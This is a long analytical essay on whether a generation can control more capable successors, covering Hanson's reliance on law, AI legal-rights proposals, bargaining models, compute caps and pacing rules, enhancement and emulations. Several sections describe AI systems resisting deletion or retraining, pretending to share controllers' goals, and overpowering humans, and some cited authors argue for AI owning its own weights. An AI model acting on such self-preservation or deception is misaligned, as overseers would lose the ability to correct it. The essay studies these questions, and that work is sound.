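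MacAskill's later essay for Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better*, offers a partial answer. He recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people renew them, much as Jefferson wanted constitutions to lapse after nineteen. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

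Laws that expire give a generation little control over later ones, since each generation can let the laws it dislikes lapse. They protect later generations only if the people or machines enforcing them let them end. For ems that ran a thousand times faster than humans, a twenty-year law would last 20,000 subjective years, so MacAskill suggests that some laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

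## Law and property in place of command

Hanson would prefer that earlier generations stop trying to decide what later ones want and rely instead on law, property and competition, which already protect ordinary people from far more powerful firms and states. This would not give anyone strong control, but it might give earlier generations a safe retirement.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson says that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, he thinks humans will mostly need robots that respect their property. Most of his students wanted weak robots that were stupid, short-lived and easily killed. Two dozen experts at a workshop were willing to accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing something, and he compares the choice to having to leave one's country for another. Few people would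 look for a country where the people were sickly, or choose one by its answers to a survey of values. They would want a country that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Retirees would care less about whether it valued their skills, and Hanson thinks humans will be in a similar position.

One objection is that shared values would be better still. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if pleasing them were the economy's main goal. Hanson argues that law is easier to achieve. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he compares it with philosopher David Chalmers's ideal, in which people could prove that AI systems, and every system those systems built, would always keep certain good values. Even attempting that would take very strict controls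 over everyone, whereas societies have enforced contracts for centuries.

A reader of the 2009 post asked why designers who could make robots value the law would not also give them other good values. This is a good question if robots obey the law because their makers built them to. Hanson's proposal is more distinctive if robots obey the law because other robots would punish them for breaking it.

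### Why powerful agents might keep the law

In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), Hanson imagines a mostly peaceful world in which software does nearly every job. Its many parts would do different tasks for different organisations, and some would need to keep control over others. People keep control over one another with law, property rights, constitutions, chains of command and sometimes democracy. Hanson expects advanced software to keep using versions of all of these because they work and are hard to replace. If the law stops software from stealing from other software, it may also protect humans from such theft.

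He also expects most failures to be local. Most software would do narrow jobs, where the main danger is doing them badly. The serious risks would come from software with broad tasks, such as investment, management and government, and would fall mainly on the people who had chosen to rely on it. Investors could lose their money, and citizens whose police took orders from an AI could be jailed. To protect everyone else, he relies on competition and liability insurance, as in his case for waiting.

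The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why selfish agents might protect a weak minority. Law works as a very large group's promise to side with the victim whenever some members attack others. Anyone who wants to rob the minority must persuade most of the powerful members to break that promise at the same time, and each person they approach might report them. If each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot, a plot among three stays secret 97 per cent of the time, but a plot among a thousand almost never does. Potential recruits must also consider that a group that had robbed one minority would find it easier to rob another, which could include many of the robbers.

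Neither reason depends on kindness, so both could apply to artificial minds. But both require power to be spread among many agents that don't automatically act together, and a million copies of one AI system might act as a single agent. A clear line between the victims and everyone else is also dangerous, because the powerful could all expect one another to turn on the same group without having to plot. They might also stop at that group, so none of them would fear being next. The essay therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, trade and friendship between them, and one set of laws for everyone. Hanson similarly advises playing down the difference between "them" and "us".

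It may be hard to make humans and AI systems look alike. Ems (emulations of human brains) and genetically enhanced people would blur the line with ordinary humans much more, since many of them would have ordinary human parents or friends.

### Living on investments

If machines did all the work, humans would have to live on what they owned. In the em economy Hanson describes, ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, while humans own most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments. The ems could easily buy the rest but don't care enough to, as long as their cities get energy, raw materials and cooling.

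Asset values should rise about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, savings of $10,000 that kept pace would be worth about $10 million after ten months. Humans could then lose nearly all their share of the world's wealth and still be richer than before, unless the price of land, food or energy rose just as fast.

People with no savings would be much worse off. Hanson says that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. The *World Inequality Report* of 2022 estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2 per cent of its wealth, so his plan would protect billions of people only if somebody gave them shares or an income first.

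In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of contracts for retirement and bequests. Older people could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He expects descendants to hesitate before breaking such contracts, because so much of their own society would depend on contract law. His expectation seems more plausible for pensions than for loyalties, because courts can verify a pension payment more easily than a person's loyalty, and judges have often set aside the wishes of the dead.

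A reader of that post described how humans could lose everything without any theft. A hundred trillion AI systems might outvote ten billion humans and remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They might pay for the air of every human already alive but charge those born later the market price. The same reader pointed out that hyperinflation could wipe out old savings. Property rights protect people only from the harms that the law forbids, and the most powerful voters or rulers decide what those are.

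### Upheavals in a faster economy

Even a good legal system can collapse in a war or revolution. Hanson suggests that the rate of such events may rise in line with economic growth. If so, the danger in a given number of years depends on how often the economy doubles. The table shows how likely owners' property is to survive fifty years if they have a fixed chance of losing everything at each doubling.

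| Chance of expropriation per doubling | Economy doubles every 15 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 99.97 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 99.7 per cent | 95 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 97 per cent | 61 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

If each doubling of the economy carried a 0.1 per cent risk of losing one's property, a person today could almost ignore it, but someone in an economy that doubled every month would have little better than an even chance of keeping their property. These rates are invented, and 0.1 per cent is probably too low for a single country. Shareholders in Russia lost everything after 1917, and those in China after 1949. People who spread their savings across many countries did much better, but a worldwide upheaval would leave them nowhere safe to invest.

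The last column also assumes six hundred doublings of the economy, but if energy use grew at the same rate, it would equal the Sun's entire output after about 44. If each doubling carried a 0.1 per cent risk of ending property, property would have about a 96 per cent chance of surviving all 44.

The danger is greater if upheavals come more often when people think and act faster. Ems that ran a thousand times faster than humans would live through 50,000 years of their own history in fifty calendar years. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance of an upheaval in every fifteen of their own years, human property would have only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving the fifty calendar years. Hanson calls instability in em civilisation, such as wars and revolutions, probably the main long-run risk to humans, and notes that a few calendar years might contain a few millennia of em history.

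He therefore advises humans to find allies that think fast. Some people could become ems and look after the interests of those who stayed biological, and humans could use AI systems as protectors. Retired ems, who would run more slowly to save money, would face many of the same risks as humans and would also want stability. But a client can't watch an ally that thinks a thousand times faster, so this advice brings back part of the problem that law was supposed to avoid.

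### When the strong no longer need the weak

Carlsmith doubts that law would bind agents who held most of the hard power, meaning the ability to win by force. Law restrains strong people today because even stronger groups enforce it. If nearly all the police, soldiers and judges were AI systems, humans would depend on those systems choosing to protect them.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a 2023 post by Hanson, makes a similar objection to his comparison with firms. It accepts that large organisations are in some sense superintelligent, but predicts that AI systems will be far more so, and argues that people's success in managing groups of humans is little evidence that they could manage such systems. Hanson had written that some AI-run ventures would periodically suffer something like a coup, but that humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the world.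 In the comments, he added that his critic was assuming a single dominant AI from the start.

Hanson's answer covers a single system rebelling, but not the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms and states stop needing people even though no system rebels.

Weak groups with valuable property have often lost it. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But settlers wanted the land more than anything the Cherokee could sell them, and the Cherokee could no longer defend it. In 1838 federal troops forced out most of those who remained, about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 died. Native Americans later lost land through the law itself. An 1887 act divided many reservations into private plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native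 American holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934.

Societies rarely rob elderly people, even though the young could easily do so, so the elderly seem a better precedent. But the elderly can vote, their children usually love them, and young people expect to be old one day. That last reason would also apply to ems who expected to retire. Most artificial minds would never expect to become human, so self-interest would give them less reason to protect human pensions.

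### Legal rights for AI systems

Law might last longer if it gave AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. AI systems are currently property, and their owners may delete or retrain them. A system with its own goals therefore has a reason to resist, and humans who know this have a reason to shut it down first.

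They model this as a game in which humans and AIs can either attack or leave each other alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if both had held back.

The two sides can't solve this by signing a contract not to fight, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract in which, for example, an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. The series of trades also has to be open-ended, because if both sides knew which trade would be the last, each could plan to attack just before it.

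Peace is still not guaranteed, since each side will want to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose that trading peacefully would earn each side a total of *V*. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also hold back is at least

1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

Each side would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of the other with 1,667 trades, 50 per cent sure with 2,000, and only about 4 per cent sure with 10,000. Trade could also end for some other reason, and if every trade had more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, the expected total would never reach 5,000. The rights therefore help most when both sides expect to trade profitably for a long time. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting them early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

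Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern humans with roughly similar abilities, who could remain useful to one another.

Salib and Goldstein also mention a case that fits their model badly. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Other merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, and the country's trade suffered. The model treats each side as a single player that counts all its own losses, but in Portugal the inquisitors got the money while other people bore most of the losses. Some AI systems could similarly profit from robbing humans even if AI systems as a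 group would lose by it.

Matthew Barnett makes a similar case for rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argues that AI systems without legal freedoms have a reason to pretend to share their controllers' goals, because honesty could get them shut down or modified. Humans would then have to keep outwitting increasingly capable systems, which he thinks is unstable. He expects AI systems with rights to work and trade within existing institutions, as genetically enhanced people probably would if they became smarter than everyone else. That expectation is reasonable for enhanced people, who would grow up in human families, but the comparison assumes that artificial minds would find peaceful life just as attractive.

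*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights for AI would make an off-switch illegal. It argues that courts could weigh an AI system's rights against human safety and allow a shutdown after due process, as human rights law does in other conflicts. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI system own the computing power it needs and its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that such systems would support the arrangement partly to protect themselves from one another, which is similar to Hanson's reason for expecting law to last.

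### What a peaceful bargain would leave for humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for AI systems that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves and would gain nothing from trade. They think systems could become very capable before reaching that point. An AI system that was better than humans at everything might still hire humans to look after its computers if it was short of chips and had more valuable uses for the chips it had. But if it was short of energy, which humans also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

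Avoiding war doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. In one example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so each would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99 per cent, humans could expect only 0.8 per cent from a war, and might accept a peace that left them with 1 per cent.

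Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, develops this into a formal critique of Hanson's view and of the hope that trade can replace alignment. In the model, humans need a share *x* of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without any human help, and γ the fraction that humans could destroy in a conflict. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them the share they need only if

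*x* < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. If the AI could produce 80 per cent of its output alone and humans couldn't hurt it, it would be willing to leave them up to 20 per cent of the resources, twice what they need. Once it could produce 95 per cent alone, it would leave them at most 5 per cent. If humans could destroy a tenth of its output, that limit would rise to 15 per cent. When the AI no longer needs humans at all, they stay as well off as before only if they can threaten to destroy a larger share of its output than the share of resources they need, or if the AI cares about them.

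This shows that trade alone can't protect people whom nobody needs. The result applies less to law among many AI systems, because it treats AI as a single party. Hanson could reply that other AI systems would punish theft for their own reasons, and so impose a penalty that humans could not. The model also suggests that very great abundance would help. If resources became ten thousand times as productive, humans would need only a ten-thousandth of them. The AI would give up that share in return for even slight human help, but not if it got no help and had nothing to fear.

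Other economists are more hopeful. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers superintelligent systems that want resources and place no value on human welfare. If several of them compete, each will take less than it could, because humans would otherwise move to a rival. If one patient system rules alone, it will leave people enough to keep producing. If neither condition holds, humans can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. There is then nothing worth stealing, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. In his account, the worst outcome happens only if humans can neither punish the AI nor go elsewhere, and the AI is short-sighted.

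All of this assumes the AI wants what humans produce. A patient AI that could get more from the same land by clearing it of people would have no reason to wait. Even where Thompson's argument holds, humans might keep only enough to stay productive, which is much less than the comfortable retirement Hanson expects.

Salib and Goldstein would try to keep AI systems from becoming so independent. They would deny AI systems the rights to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would punish attempts to gain political or military power. Humans could also prepare to wreck advanced chip production in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems more than people. These rules would separate AI systems from humans in law, which *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against. The rules would work only while humans, or AI systems on their side, could still detect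 and punish violations.

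## Limiting how far successors pull ahead

A generation could try to prevent a large capability gap instead of dividing it into small steps. It could refuse to build far more capable successors, build them slowly enough to keep up, or make itself more capable.

### Refusing to build them

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should forbid AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or comes with guarantees that people can control it. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent system that only answers questions isn't autonomous.

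Aguirre thinks the capability gap itself makes control impossible. He gives the example of a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times faster, and then of a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern wouldn't be in control. The fern comparison overstates his case, because a fern has no wishes, whereas people can say what they want and notice some of the results. The executive is a fairer comparison, though even the executive would have serious trouble staying in control.

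His plan relies on computing hardware being scarce. Anyone can copy software, but only one firm makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and one other makes the vast majority of the chips. Chips can also carry security features like those that let a phone reject unapproved software. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering a coded signal. If it replied within a thousandth of a second, it could be no more than 150 kilometres from the sender. It could also refuse to connect to chips outside an approved group, or stop working when its licence ran out.

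Aguirre proposes four measures:

1. Developers report the computation behind any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.
2. Governments cap the total at 10²⁷ operations and the speed at 10²⁰ a second, and adjust both caps as they learn more.
3. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties are liable for any harm, even if nobody can show that they were careless.
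4. Regulators license systems in tiers, and demand numerical guarantees of safety before anyone builds the most capable ones.

The caps mainly defend against superintelligence. Aguirre relies on liability and licensing for systems closer to human level, because a cap loose enough to allow useful tools would probably also allow some dangerous systems.

He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain. He cites a study that found that the price of a given amount of computing performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, and that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. The table assumes that both trends apply to advanced AI and that training a system at the cap costs $1 billion today.

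| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | $1 billion |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | $1.7 million |
| 10 | 10²³ | $3,000 |
| 20 | 10¹⁹ | 1 cent |

Physical limits would probably stop these trends well before the last row, and a ban would slow them by ending much of the research behind them. But after even ten years of such progress, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a few thousand dollars, not just a few companies with enormous data centres.

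When Aguirre wrote, in March 2025, no company had trained a system that reached his cap. Companies have since built much more capable systems, and he warns that it is extremely difficult to withdraw a system once people are using it. He doesn't ask for the ban to be permanent. Later generations might choose to build AGI they could control, or even to let machines run the world if convinced the machines would do it better. His plan would protect their right to choose, so it isn't strong control. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), though Congress could repeal even a permanent ban.

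### Slowing down

A company or country that stops alone may lose to its rivals. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that nobody in the race feels able to stop as long as one competitor keeps going. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies made a similar point in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

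The signers asked for the means to slow down, but not for anyone to slow down yet. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and they agreed on little beyond this request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signer from Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

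Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed. In September he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and because he thinks people can build it safely and will benefit enormously from it. His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models.

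The effect of a wait depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, researchers keep working with the old model and get through what the new one would have done in 30 days, so they lose 30 days. More generally, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *w* days costs

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days,

as long as the next model takes longer than *w* to build. After four models that each doubled the speed, the total delay would be 120 days.

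More detailed estimates come from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland (2026) gives the group's own results in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
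|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These figures are very uncertain, and the two sets don't confirm each other because they come from one model. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would provide less time than that.

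Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's median estimate is that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company can give up much of its lead without delaying the technology much.

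How long America could slow down alone depends largely on China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind, but estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. That makes a modest American slowdown safer than it looks, but it doesn't show that one country could maintain a limit for decades.

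VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies were seeking rules whose fixed costs they could afford and start-ups couldn't. The charge is reasonable for audits and assessments, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would most burden whoever had the best model and wouldn't affect the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. We also can't infer much from Anthropic's motives about whether the rule would work.

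In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that something far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

Altman and Brockman would measure AI capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted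 that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. AI overtook people on that measure years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most work.

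### Making people more capable

If the limit rises with human ability, people could safely have more capable successors by improving themselves first. One method is for parents to choose among embryos using a genetic prediction of intelligence. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

*i* × *r* × 7.5 IQ points.

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically stands above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos, and *r* is the accuracy of the prediction, which is 1 if it is perfect. The 7.5 is an estimate of how much embryos from the same parents vary, from a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. A perfect prediction would therefore gain about 11.5 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the predictions then available would gain about 2.5.

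Genetic predictions have improved since, but children still take about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies release new models every few months. Shulman and Bostrom also considered a faster method, in which scientists turn stem cells from embryos into eggs and sperm, fitting several generations of selection into a few years. They estimated that five rounds might gain up to 65 IQ points. The children would then be far more capable than their parents, and that gap would be a new concern.

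Adults could use links between brains and computers without waiting for a generation to grow up. In 2023 two research teams used brain implants to help people who could no longer speak communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. Ordinary conversation is about 160, so these devices restore part of a lost ability and don't yet give anyone a new one. Bostrom doubts that a faster connection would help healthy people much. The eye already sends the brain around ten million bits a second, and the hard part is making sense of them. A person with a direct link to a much more capable AI system would get its advice sooner but might be no better at judging it. Aguirre fears that people whose AI systems keep giving good advice will end up just clicking "yes, go ahead".

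### Emulations as an intermediate step

Hanson argues that today's people would have more influence on the distant future if ems replaced humans first and other kinds of machines replaced ems later, because two gradual transitions would preserve more of the present world than one abrupt one. People whose brains were copied, and even their parents and grandparents, could hope to have shaped the ems. Ems could also take over human jobs and social roles with little change, so nations, professions and firms might survive the transition. The later machines would have to fit into an economy that ems had built, and their designers might borrow parts of em brains.

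The argument is plausible, but AI seems to be coming before ems. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and an em would also need an accurate model of how each kind of cell behaves. AI may speed up that work, but artificial minds could already be running the world by the time ems arrived.

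Even in Hanson's order, few people would have much influence through their own copies, because he expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive humans. He also thinks em democracies would probably weight votes by speed. If a trillion ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, and eight billion humans voted under the same rule, the humans would have 0.0008 per cent of the votes. Hanson describes a larger legacy, but it falls far short of strong control.

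Ems might still make good guards for the generation that produced them, because their employers could test them in ways that nobody can test a person. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman described how groups of copied ems could act almost as one organism. An employer could begin with someone who had proved loyal, save a copy, and put it through many simulated temptations that it couldn't tell from real ones. Copies that passed would go to work, and the employer could delete them after each task or reset them to the saved state. The copies might accept this if they cared more about their shared purpose than about their own survival. Shulman argued that competition would favour such groups, because they could trust their members more than other organisations can.

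This would greatly reduce employers' usual uncertainty about what kind of agent they have hired. But if a copy passed a thousand tests without a single betrayal, its employer could be 95 per cent confident only that its betrayal rate in similar situations was below about 0.3 per cent. Among a million copies at work, that would still allow up to 3,000 betrayals. Copies that shared a weakness might also all betray their employer on the same day. And the copies would be loyal to the group's purpose or to whoever had selected them, which might be a single company or dictator. Everyone else would face a large, disciplined and very fast workforce that wasn't loyal to them.

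### Whether enhanced people would be a threat

Enhanced people and ems are also more capable successors, so making them could replace one control problem with another. In 2002 the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for a treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They predicted that enhanced people would see ordinary humans as inferior and might enslave or slaughter them. They also thought ordinary humans who expected this might kill the enhanced people first.

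Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replied that there would probably be a continuous range of abilities instead of two hostile species. It added that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already unite to enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. Height is a weak comparison, since being tall doesn't help people organise and greater intelligence might. The reply about a continuous range is stronger, provided that enhancements spread widely and each one is small. A few families with access to the 65-point method would be well outside the range.

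In a 2013 paper, Nicholas Agar argued that sufficiently enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than ordinary people, just as most of us think people have a higher status than mice. It might then be right, rather than cruel, for them to sacrifice ordinary people for their own important needs. Allen Buchanan disagrees. He holds that any being that can reason about morality and answer for its actions has full moral status, and that being better at these things doesn't raise that status.

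Even if Buchanan is right, enhanced people might not agree with him. He also takes seriously the subtler danger that they might reorganise work and politics around abilities that others lack. Someone who can't read is at a much greater disadvantage in a modern city than in a medieval village, though nobody designed the city to exclude them.

A good reply to the fear of slaughter is that enhanced people would start with human values, and the first of them would mostly love their ordinary parents. This reply is less reassuring about their grandchildren, who might know no unenhanced people. Human values also haven't stopped people from treating less capable animals very badly, which is the comparison that makes Agar's argument troubling. And children have always started with human values and still taken control from their parents, so an older generation could be safe among enhanced descendants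 but have no power over them.

### What a lasting limit would need

To last for generations, a limit would have to cover everyone able to break it, and violations would have to be detectable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better, partly because a bomb needs a rare ingredient. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) notes that at least two people have worked out plausible designs for a homemade bomb, and that fissile material remains the bottleneck. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for now. Genetic enhancement has none, because clinics use much the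 same methods to screen embryos for disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, three years after leading scientists had agreed that attempting this would be irresponsible. A court sent him to prison, but only after the babies had been born.

Nielsen is impressed that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but he doubts that this tells us much about the next thousand. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years, but it would have practically no chance of avoiding one for a thousand. Risk would accumulate in the same way over a long chain of handovers, so a limit on successors could work for a long time and then fail. A single failure might be permanent, because people might not be able to get rid of a far more capable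 successor once it existed.

Later generations would also have to want the limit. They would be the ones giving up whatever cures and wealth more capable successors could provide, and they could change the law. Only something like the permanent world authority described earlier could enforce the limit against their will. Without one, a founding generation could cap its successors' abilities perfectly during its own lifetime and still lose control, as generations ordinarily do, to children no more capable than itself.

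## Whether earlier generations should control later ones

If people today capped the abilities of everyone who came after them, a later generation might go without cures it could otherwise have had. Its members would want to know what gave long-dead strangers the right to decide this. Parents decide a great deal for small children, and parliaments pass laws that outlast their members, but children grow up and later parliaments can repeal the laws. A generation with strong control over later ones would overrule capable adults who could not change its decision.

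### Whether the dead may bind the living

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to control later ones. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and keep what it produces without using up the property itself. He argued that if people could pledge their land to pay debts after their deaths, they could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the earth would then belong to the dead.

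Jefferson calculated how long a generation could bind itself. He first imagined a generation whose members all came of age together at 21 and died together at 55. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then used a French mortality table to estimate that half of the adults alive at any time would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He wrote that enforcing a law or constitution for longer than that was "an act of force and not of right". Because Americans live much longer now, the same calculation would give a little over thirty years.

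In one example of what he feared, Louis XV borrows a fortune from Genoa and pays no interest for 19 years, after which France pays 12.5 per cent of the original sum every year for ever. The lenders lose nothing by waiting, because a debt at 5 per cent compound interest grows about two and a half times in 19 years. Louis's generation spends the money on food and drink, and people who never agreed to the loan pay for it.

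Jefferson argued that being able to repeal old laws is not enough to make later generations free. He said that representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a law can survive even when most people oppose it. If laws lapse unless renewed, a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to get a vote through the assembly.

Madison set out his doubts in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. The dead also left improvements, and whoever benefits from these owes something in return. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as a debt taken on to repel a conquest whose effects would have lasted for generations. Some are mainly for the benefit of posterity, and Madison thought this was perhaps true of the debt the United States then owed. In his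 view, fairness requires only that the debts the dead leave to the living not exceed the benefits they leave them. Madison also feared that if all laws lapsed after a fixed term, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over who should own what afterwards. He preferred to say that anyone who doesn't object to an established law has tacitly agreed to it. Without some idea of tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would not bind people who came of age after it was adopted.

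Madison is right that obligations can pass from one generation to the next, but those he describes are limited. A lender can demand repayment but can't choose the borrower's religion. By his reasoning, people who built AI systems or paid to enhance their children might have a claim to a generous pension, but not to strong control. Tacit agreement also means little unless the person could have refused, and successors designed to agree would agree to anything.

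Jefferson's rule also has a gap, because under it a law would never expire if nobody died. But if ems doubled in number every month, newcomers would outnumber the original voters in little more than a month, even with every original voter still alive. The principle behind his rule, that the living majority should govern, would then end the law. It is also unclear who would count as a newcomer, since each copy of a voter would remember having voted for the law.

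### Power over descendants

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as their instrument. People who own aeroplanes or radio stations can stop others from using them, or can use them for bombing and propaganda. Contraception lets people now alive decide who will live later.

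Lewis added that power over descendants cannot grow for every generation. Each generation influences those that follow it and resists those that came before. A generation that could make its descendants whatever it pleased would probably have freed itself from its ancestors' wishes, and everyone after it would have less power than people have now. Even within that generation, he expected a few hundred people to rule billions.

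Strong control is hard to defend as a general right of ancestors, because only one generation in a line can have it. If a hundred generations had equal claims, someone who did not know which one they would belong to would have a 1 per cent chance of being among the rulers. They might still accept the arrangement if they had reason to expect the rulers to protect the other ninety-nine generations.

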